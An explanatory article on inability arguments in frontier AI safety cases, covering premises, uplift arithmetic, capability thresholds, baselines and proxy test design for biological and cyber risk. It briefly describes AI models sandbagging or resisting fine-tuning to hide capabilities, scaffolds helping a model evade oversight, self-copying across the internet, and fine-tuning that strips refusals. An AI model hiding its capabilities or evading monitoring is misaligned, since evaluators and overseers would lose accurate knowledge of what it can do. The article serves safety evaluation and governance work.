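# Inability arguments for frontier AI models: how to show that a model cannot meaningfully help cause a harm

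## What an inability argument claims

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is too weak to cause a named harm, or to help anyone cause it, even with every safeguard removed. For instance, a developer might argue that a new language model could not bring someone without scientific training meaningfully closer to a biological weapon, no matter how that person phrased the questions or how willingly the model answered. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, use such arguments when they decide whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it. If the argument is sound, the model needs no special protection against that harm, but a developer who relies on an unsound argument may release a dangerous model without that protection.

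*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its standard form. It requires that the model be incapable of causing the harm in any setting where it could realistically end up, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The paper addresses catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but the argument has the same form for harms of any size.

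### The safety case around the argument

An inability argument usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on checking designs against fixed rules. A plant could pass every rule without its builders asking whether the plant as a whole was safe. Safety cases now appear in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

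Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The scope specifies which version of the system the case covers, who has access to it, and for how long. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, which consists of observable facts such as test results. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

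*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which drafts an inability argument for cyberattacks, defines the terms claim, evidence and defeater, which come up constantly in this work. A claim is a statement about the world. Claims near the top of a case tend to be vague ("the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers"), and the author breaks them down into claims specific enough to check, such as that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a given set of tasks. Evidence directly supports the claims at the bottom of the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound.

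*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a typical defeater. Developers usually deploy a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and a working loop. The scaffold might supply an ability to evade oversight that the model lacked when evaluators tested it. The argument's conclusion would then be wrong even though the test results were accurate. The same paper adds that many such defeaters would invalidate an inability argument used alone, but would do less damage to a safety case that also relies on controls.

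In practice, an inability argument often claims that a model falls below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers with published policies and found such thresholds among the policies' common elements. Falling below a threshold shows that a model is safe only if the threshold is set at the right level. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a justification of the thresholds as well as proof that the developer followed its policy.

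### Three other ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues compare an inability argument to pointing out that the would-be robber of a diamond is an infant and so can't steal it.

In a control argument, the model could cause the harm, but the developer argues that monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it, as jail stops an able-bodied robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well anyway, like a robber who is free and capable but does not steal. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser's judgement that other systems are safe replaces the evaluators' own, as when the head of a security company vouches for the diamond. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference as AI systems became more powerful.

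The difference matters when someone gets past the safeguards. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. A thief may copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run the model on private machines without the developer's filters. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite of both control and trustworthiness arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise assumes, in its example of an argument from restrictions, that nobody will steal the weights. An inability argument needs no such assumption, because it claims that the model could not meaningfully help cause the harm even without safeguards.

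This difference determines which arguments a developer can make for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The developer gives up the prerequisite of control and trustworthiness arguments as soon as it publishes the weights. Publication is also irreversible because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a developer cannot effectively take a model offline when other people hold copies.

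Refusal is easy to mistake for inability. A model that declines to discuss pathogens may still know a great deal about them, and someone with access to its weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning (training the existing model further on additional data). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers did this to their own open-weight model, gpt-oss, by adding a stage of training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the method could preserve the model's scores on general benchmarks. Such training produces a helpful-only model, which testers use so that refusals do not hide capability.

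Anthropic reported both kinds of result when it tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on running influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously, while the fully trained version refused. Only the helpful-only result supports an inability argument. The refusal supports a trustworthiness argument, and would give no protection against a person able to retrain the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* blurs this distinction by putting trained refusal and outright incapacity under one heading, even though it describes incapacity as holding "regardless of how it is modified or used".

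An inability argument can also depend on an unstated safeguard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers from privileges such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. A safety case that relies on this advantage fails once the weights leak, because the attacker then has the same privileges. Similarly, a developer's promise to watch for new scaffolds and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous is useful only while the developer controls every copy. For an inability argument to hold after a theft, evaluators have to test the model as a well-equipped thief would use it.

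### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues build the argument from six premises. The premises refer to a red team, a group the developer appoints to look for ways to make a system do harm.

1. The red team has identified the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that a model unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
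3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning aimed at getting it to succeed.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with real attackers, and with the model, at finding harmful strategies.

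The only premise of an inability argument that is a test result is that the model failed the tasks. Readers need the other premises to interpret that result, and a published table of results leaves most of them unstated.

In their example, terrorists try to develop a biological weapon by asking a chatbot for detailed instructions. Nobody can responsibly test that directly, so the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of questions related to such work. A model able to guide the whole project would be able to answer the questions, so a model that cannot answer them cannot guide the project. This inference works only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the real one. If the proxy task is harder than the real one or irrelevant to it, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

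Red-teamers can check that a model's failure is genuine by performing the tasks themselves and training the model on recordings of their work. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called this method, supervised fine-tuning, the gold standard. They trusted it more than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Reinforcement learning does not directly encourage intelligent exploration, so a model may keep failing only because it never tries a good approach.

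Supervised fine-tuning can miss capabilities too. The model might be able to do the task in a different way from the one recorded, the recordings might be too few or too alike, or the training run might go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues admit that the conditions under which the method works are not well understood, and they call for further research.

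An inability argument can also become outdated. A model that cannot help with a weapon today might, after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infer steps it had been missing. A developer can keep testing after release, which again requires secure weights, or can forecast the gains and allow for them in advance. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues include a buffer for one year of expected improvement from scaffolds and prompting, and for further training with on the order of a tenth of the computing power used in the model's original training. Once gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

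The red team will certainly overlook something, but the premise requires only that it be competitive with potential attackers. A team that can outdo isolated amateurs may not match a state, so the developer has to specify who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how strongly they want to cause the harm.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one prompt, scaffold or round of training with which the model does the task. Showing an inability is harder because the tester has to rule out every method a real attacker might use, after trying only some of them.

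Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. They cite tests of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. In the original benchmark, it exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An inability argument based on the 5% figure would have been badly wrong, even though the measurement was accurate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that models sometimes have capabilities the research community doesn't know about, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

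Even a success shows only that the model can do the tested task. Whether that ability carries over to real harm depends on how closely the test resembles the real task, so the lower bound also needs some interpretation.

The thesis that tests cannot establish upper bounds seems too strong if taken literally, because it would rule out all inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues name GPT-2, an early, weak language model, as one that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine a scaffold that would change this. GPT-2 falls much further short of the capability needed to cause harm than the model in the buffer-overflow case did. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, the gap between a model's measured capability and the level at which harm becomes possible. Testers can estimate this margin by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task, or separate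 components of it, and recording where the model starts to fail.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that misuse is the easier case. A human attacker can use only the capabilities that a human can draw out, so evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing them out. A model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no tester found, or might sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test). Developers have made inability arguments about that kind of risk too, but those arguments need stronger premises. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one that Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

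### How far the argument reaches

Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as strong in practicality, strong in maximum strength and weak in scalability. Strong practicality means that a frontier company could make the argument within about a year, without fundamental research advances. In their detailed discussion, they are a little more cautious and rate practicality as "moderate - strong", because characterising when fine-tuning reveals a capability could take significant research. Strong maximum strength means that the argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own, provided the margin of safety is large.

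The mark for scalability is weak because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system copying itself across the internet at a profit. The argument is strongest when a model is far below the thresholds, and each more capable model narrows that margin, so the argument weakens well before any threshold is crossed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* likewise says that confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because doubts about the tests, the thresholds and possible sandbagging then matter more.

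In 2024, however, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers "largely rely on implicit or explicit inability arguments" for current systems. Buhl and colleagues found that system cards, the reports companies publish alongside new models, arguably contained this argument. They did not expect it to remain the main argument if capabilities kept advancing. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

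After that point, the same reasoning is still used in control arguments. These have the same structure as inability arguments, except that the red team tries to show that users and models cannot evade the safeguards. The AI Security Institute also expects a case based on safeguards against misuse to include a claim that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

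## Stating the claim: whose ability, to do what, compared with what

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of achieving something when they have the model instead of the baseline, meaning the tools they would otherwise have used. To make the claim that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" to makers of biological weapons testable, a developer has to specify who the person is, what harm they are trying to cause, what the baseline contains and how large an increase counts as meaningful.

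Changing the person, the task or the comparison can reverse the conclusion. A model that explains standard laboratory technique may help an undergraduate a lot but not a professor. It may add a lot to what the undergraduate could find with a search engine, but nothing to what last year's chatbots already offered. It may help with a known weapon but not with designing a new one. An author who doesn't specify all three in advance can choose the most convenient interpretation after seeing the results.

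### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p₀ be the person's chance of success with the baseline tools and p₁ the chance with the model added. There are two common ways to express uplift:

- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ / p₀

If the model raises someone's chance of success from 1% to 5%, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 5. If it raises the chance from 50% to 54%, the difference is the same but the ratio is only 1.08. Multiplying the difference by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. The ratio measures how many times more likely success has become, and it can be large even when success remains very unlikely.

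Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure. They define it over performance in general, so it can compare scores or speeds as well as success rates. They also want researchers to plan studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a ratio of 5. If nobody can do the task without the model, p₀ is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

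A control group with no successes is weak evidence that p₀ is zero. If the true rate were 5%, a group of 20 people would produce no successes about 36% of the time. The difference stays finite in such cases, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

The ratio also has a ceiling. If 30% of people complete a task without help, even perfect help can't raise the ratio above 3.3, so a fivefold limit applied to that task would never be reached. An author who adopts such a limit has to apply it to the whole project or work out the smaller limit it implies for each part.

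Fixing the size in advance also lets researchers use equivalence testing, a statistical method for showing that an effect lies within bounds chosen beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this method. A study that only finds no statistically significant uplift may have been too small to detect it.

### Small gains along a chain

Causing a serious harm usually takes several steps, and small gains at each one multiply. Suppose a project has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a person without the model has a 30% chance at each. Their chance of completing the project is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the model raises their chance at each step to 50%, their chance of completing the project becomes 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, which is roughly 13 times higher.

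Now suppose a second model raises the chance of success on one step from 30% to 90% and doesn't change the other four. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.73%, only three times the original. A tester who looked for the largest improvement on any single step would rank the second model as more dangerous, although the first would lead to more than four times as many successes.

By the same arithmetic, the whole project becomes five times likelier if each step's chance of success rises by a factor of only about 1.38 (the fifth root of 5), from 30% to about 41%. Many people would call that gain modest, but a test of one step has to be sensitive enough to detect it.

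The ratio of 13 depends on the assumption that success at each step is independent, but someone who is good at one step is probably better than average at the others. In the extreme case where the same 30% of people succeed at every step and the model raises that share to 50%, the overall ratio is only 1.67. Real attackers can also repeat a step that went wrong. The 13 is therefore not an estimate of real uplift, but small gains at every step don't show that the overall gain is small.

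### How many people try

Expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

With 100 independent attempts at the hypothetical project, the expected number of successes rises from 0.24 to 3.1, and the chance of at least one success rises from about 22% to 96%. If the model also makes the project look feasible to people who would otherwise never have started, and attempts grow to 300, the expected number is about 9.4. An uplift study with a fixed number of recruits measures the change in the chance of success but not the change in the number of attempts.

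*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, leaves open whether uplift should be treated as cumulative, with many novices together tipping the balance between attackers and defenders, or as one actor becoming able to carry out a large attack. Showing that a model would not enable one actor to carry out such an attack does not rule out cumulative uplift, because a small increase per person can still add up.

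### What the published thresholds specify

Capability thresholds settle some of these choices and leave others to whoever writes the argument. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

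The table lists the Anthropic wordings, OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected as of January 2026.

| Threshold | Actor | Ability or harm | Baseline | How much help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated | "significantly help" |
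| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and deploying novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
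| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Not stated | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | None needed for one route; someone who supplies a high-level goal for the other | Developing exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devising and executing novel attacks | Not stated | The model does the work itself |
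| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | High-impact cyberattacks | Not stated | "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Amazon, cyber | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools | "material uplift" |

Developers use words like "significantly", "meaningfully", "sufficient" and "material" where a precise threshold would need a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers therefore have to use their own judgement, and that the ambiguity may make it harder to compare companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other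 industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores rate only what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company could have a precise limit that it doesn't publish, but readers of its inability argument couldn't check the result against that limit.

Google DeepMind's cyber wording is unusual because it refers to expected harm, which in principle covers the number of attackers as well as each attacker's chance of success. But the wording doesn't specify an actor, so testers would have to decide whom to recruit.

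When developers do name an actor, they usually name someone with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum observes that cyber frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these could do the most damage. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception, since one of the two ways to reach it concerns an expert, well-resourced attacker. Evidence about one kind of actor does not transfer easily to another. A model can help beginners a great deal without adding to what experts know, and a beginner who doesn't know what to ask may be unable to use a model that speeds up experts.

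The claim should define the harm just as carefully. OpenAI's High threshold concerns creating a known biological or chemical threat, but *ChatGPT agent*, the company's system card for a model that could act on a user's behalf, describes the threshold as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". Someone could create such a threat and fail to hurt anyone with it, so a model might reach the threshold under the first description but not the second.

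A testable version of the claim might read: "A person with an undergraduate biology degree, given six months and this model, is less than five times as likely to complete the whole project as the same person using only tools from 2021." The numbers are invented, and a reviewer might well object to them, but "no meaningful uplift" contains nothing definite to object to.

### Anthropic's rewording of CB-2

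In 2026 Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold, which affects what an inability argument has to prove. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set CB-2 at the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The weapons had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

The wording adopted in May covers models that can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to do the whole job, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes in the current policy illustrate these terms with examples of hundreds of specialists, a budget of millions of dollars, and a comparison world with only the best AI models of 2023.

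Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy updates that the new version "revises" the threshold to better track the threat of concern. But the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and adds that the arguments in past system cards for why a model fell short would also work under the new definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by an independent service that monitors company documents, reproduces that passage and points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone.

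An old argument still holds if it relied on the model giving an expert-backed team no significant help, because such a model can't replace the team's leading specialist either. It no longer holds if it relied only on the model being unable to help produce anything far worse than COVID-19, because a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 now counts.

The new wording makes inability easier to show in one important respect. A model can help a team significantly without replacing its best scientist, and because the job has to be done end to end, a developer can point to one essential part that the model can't do. In the five-step example, the model that raised every step from 30% to 50% made success about 13 times as likely without mastering any step. That would plausibly have counted as significant help under the February wording, but under the May wording the developer could argue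 that the model doesn't substitute for anyone.

In other respects the developer's task has become harder. The threshold for damage is lower, so more weapons are in scope. Because the comparison is with the models of 2023, the developer cannot discount help that newer public models already provide. The actor is now described concretely enough for testers to know roughly whom to recruit.

There is no standard test of whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, agreed with the company that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But the reviewers objected that this finding depended too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

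### Choosing the baseline

A search-only baseline measures everything that language models have added to a person's abilities, while a baseline that includes models already public measures only what the new model adds. Both comparisons are legitimate, but their results can be very different.

OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Anthropic's of 2023 models are fixed in time, so the standard does not loosen as AI improves. Amazon compares with publicly available research or tools but gives no date, so its baseline can rise whenever anyone releases something better. Suppose five models are released in turn, and each makes a harmful project 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Together they make the project more than five times as likely to succeed. A developer whose limit was a fivefold increase would never reach it by comparing each new model with the latest public one, because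 each comparison would show only a 1.4-fold increase.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, is hard to reproduce in practice. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* counts the AI-written overviews in web search among the language models that people now use every day, so a control group told to "just use search" may be using a recent model. Testers have to remove these features, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots.

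The choice of baseline also underlies a dispute over marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what other available systems already pose. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The case for this is that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the world may become less safe, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

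Stelling and colleagues reply that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken. Two companies about to release similar models could each say that its own model adds no risk because the other's will be available anyway. Both statements might be true, but the public would face two dangerous models it did not face before.

Much depends on whether the other model's risk is unavoidable. The risk from a published open-weight model is unavoidable, but a company can withdraw or restrict a model that it serves from its own computers, so a competitor should be slower to treat that model's risks as unavoidable. The comparison also has to cover safeguards, since an equally capable model with weaker protection gives attackers an easier route to the same help. A model that adds nothing to anyone's best available tool can still raise absolute risk if it is cheaper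 or reaches people who had not used that tool.

Anthropic sets conditions on its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules open the reasoning to scrutiny but set no limit on absolute risk.

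If public models can already help a novice build a weapon, a new model that adds nothing to them can help the novice too. The fact that it adds nothing may be a reason to release the new model, but it doesn't establish that the model is incapable.

### Whether information is the bottleneck

Some people doubt that information from a language model could matter much, whatever the baseline. They argue that would-be attackers fail because they lack hands-on skill, materials or a serious wish to kill, and that better explanations don't change any of these.

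History gives the argument some support. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them for a weapon. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, adds that most people have no interest in terrorism. Those who do, according to Transformer, rarely have the deep biological expertise needed for a lethal weapon.

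Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this picture and finds it alarming. If motive and skill rarely occur in the same person, then a tool that supplies the skill removes the protection. An invented figure shows how the same record can fit both views. Suppose that one person in a million, regardless of education, would carry out such an attack if able to. We would expect 0.25 such people among 250,000 biology PhDs, so a long run without a major attack is unsurprising, but 250 among 250 million adults. The rarity of attacks by experts is therefore weak evidence of how many non-experts would try if they could.

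There is also some evidence of intent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious activity between December 2025 and August 2026. That suggests some people are trying, though it doesn't establish that any of them could have caused a catastrophe. A lack of intent would reduce the number of attempts, but it wouldn't be evidence of inability, because the inability argument concerns what happens when someone who wants to cause the harm uses the model.

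Early sceptics also argued that chatbots could offer nothing that a search engine did not. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, sees a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Models can also help diagnose failed experiments, which is closer to practical skill than what a textbook offers. Transformer adds that this works for people who know what to ask for, which complete beginners often don't. Trials in which people do the physical work are needed to test how far such advice makes up for missing laboratory experience.

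Materials and logistics are also obstacles, but they don't stop everyone equally. In 2017, legitimate scientists rebuilt the horsepox virus, which is harmless to humans, from commercially ordered DNA that cost about $100,000. That sum is much more likely to stop an isolated amateur than the team described in CB-2. Logistical problems hampered even a well-organised group in 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway far less effectively than it had planned. Götting warns that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work. Most evaluations concentrate on the laboratory work, so they would miss a model that was mainly useful for planning.

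Suppose that hands-on work is the bottleneck in the chain of steps, succeeding only 1% of the time with or without the model, and that the model raises the success rate of each of the other four steps from 30% to 50%. The overall chance of success rises from 0.0081% to 0.0625%, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points. The ratio is still about 7.7, because a step that the model leaves unchanged cancels out of it. The bottleneck therefore supports a claim that absolute risk stays low for a limited number of attempts, but not a claim that the relative increase is small.

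An author who relies on a bottleneck has to show that it limits the actor named in the claim and that the model does not ease it. Hands-on skill is a plausible barrier for a novice working alone, but a much weaker one for a funded team of recent PhDs, who already have laboratory training and are short of the specialist knowledge that a strong model might supply.

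## Choosing the test tasks, the passing score and the number of attempts

Once a claim specifies an actor, a harm and a baseline, the developer needs proxy tasks to test it. A model's failure on those tasks may not show that it lacks the relevant ability if the tasks are unsuitable, the passing score is too high, or the model gets too few attempts.

### When a failed task shows inability

The argument assumes that causing the harm requires some skill S, and that anyone with S would pass task T because T demands no more than S. If both assumptions hold, a model that fails T lacks S and can't supply the skill the harm requires.

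Suppose someone has to swim one kilometre to reach an island. They won't get there if they can't swim 100 metres, but they might if they fail a five-kilometre test, because that test is harder than the crossing. If there is a bridge, even the 100-metre test is irrelevant, because they don't need to swim.

World-Class Bio, a benchmark from SecureBio, covers biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A model that fails it probably can't replace those specialists, which matters for a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2. But someone making a known agent may need none of that knowledge, so the same failure is no evidence that the model couldn't help an undergraduate make one.

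OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a test with the second problem. The model, which is specialised for biology, had to design DNA sequences that bind certain proteins better than sequences from Ledidi, a free design program. OpenAI set the threshold for significant ability at winning 80% of the comparisons, and the model fell well short. This is good evidence that the model adds little to a free tool on that task, but it supports an inability argument only if the harm requires better designs than the free tool provides.

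A task can also be too hard for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to test. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on biology tasks that involved programming, the model reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A user could fix the indentation in seconds, so such a failure is weak evidence that the model can't help.

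Evaluators can check the second premise by giving T to people who have S. If many of them fail, T requires more than S.

### A cyber template, from the top claim to the evidence

Goemans and colleagues place this inference inside a complete argument about cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think connecting test scores to a numerical risk limit would suggest more rigour than current methods allow.

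The template divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. Developers can list the main kinds of conventional attack and test for them. They can't write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring. Developers have to watch their own system, the products built on it and the wider threat landscape. They also need a policy for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

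Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters for this part of the case: harm could occur faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers every attack, but it puts all unforeseen attacks in the novel category, where the case doesn't rest on a test of inability. For an open-weight model, that part of the case has very little support.

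For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an actor, a method and a target. It then tests the model on at least the easiest ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The model "uplifts" this person if it makes them as effective as someone in a higher tier, starting with a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't enable even the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to be a high concern for the others. The defeater is that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list may omit an easier route. Working with national cybersecurity authorities reduces that risk.

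Starting with the easiest risk models also assumes that risk models can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, but a model that does little for beginners may still help experts. Joe Torres of the non-profit Active Site says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that researchers still lack good data on whether, in biology, AI most helps laboratory experts or people skilled at using AI. Testing the easiest risk model for each kind of actor the claim covers would be safer.

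The next step is to turn the chosen risk model into two sets of tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Both sets consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in the target system. In a discovery task, the solver might have to identify the file that contains a flaw and then the lines of code responsible. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a computer can score the results.

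Anyone making an inability argument has to decide whether the model must fail both the discovery tasks and the exploitation tasks, or only one set. A low score on discovery alone doesn't rule out the harm, because an attacker can look up a published flaw that the target hasn't yet fixed and then need help only with exploitation. Failing either set would be enough only if every attacker had to discover a flaw and then exploit it.

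Two more defeaters concern the tasks. Evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, especially when the company is keen to release the model. Scores on separate tasks, even taken together, may also not reflect real-world ability, because skills interact. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the tasks or following a shared task standard. A developer could also commit to the tasks before anyone has run the model on them.

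The bottom of the template contains the test results and the evidence that they are reliable. Evaluators can run fully automated tests, automated tests with human oversight, or experiments in which people work with the model. Automated tests matter even when the claim is about a human attacker, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than they would by chatting with the model. The remaining defeaters concern elicitation. Attackers may have better private data or undisclosed techniques, and a model might deliberately underperform.

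The template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues recognise that developers would hold each claim with some degree of confidence, and suggest assigning probabilities. This matters in a long argument because the whole case can be much weaker than any single claim in it. If a case needs eight independent claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Real claims are not fully independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

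### Setting the passing score from human scores

The template bases its passing scores on how well technical non-experts and apprentices perform the same tasks with only internet search. Experiments are the best way to measure this, and expert estimates can fill gaps. Goemans and colleagues warn that study volunteers may not share real attackers' motivation or practical constraints.

Setting the passing score at the human average is risky. Suppose apprentices score between 20% and 60% on a set of tasks, with an average of 40%. A model that scores 35% would fail, even though it does better than many people who can do the job. For failure to imply inability, the passing score has to be close to the lowest score of anyone with the skill.

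SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of virology laboratory work, especially how to work out why an experiment has failed. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover methods that could be misused but leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% when each answered part of the test. A passing score of 50% would fail most of them, although they presumably can do the work. A model that scored 15% might still know more than some people with laboratory skill, so its low score wouldn't show that it couldn't help a novice. The test is much better at showing that a model has reached expert level than that it is harmless.

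Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bioweapons assistance in which passing means answering more than half of the questions. This test would have the same problem if its questions were this hard.

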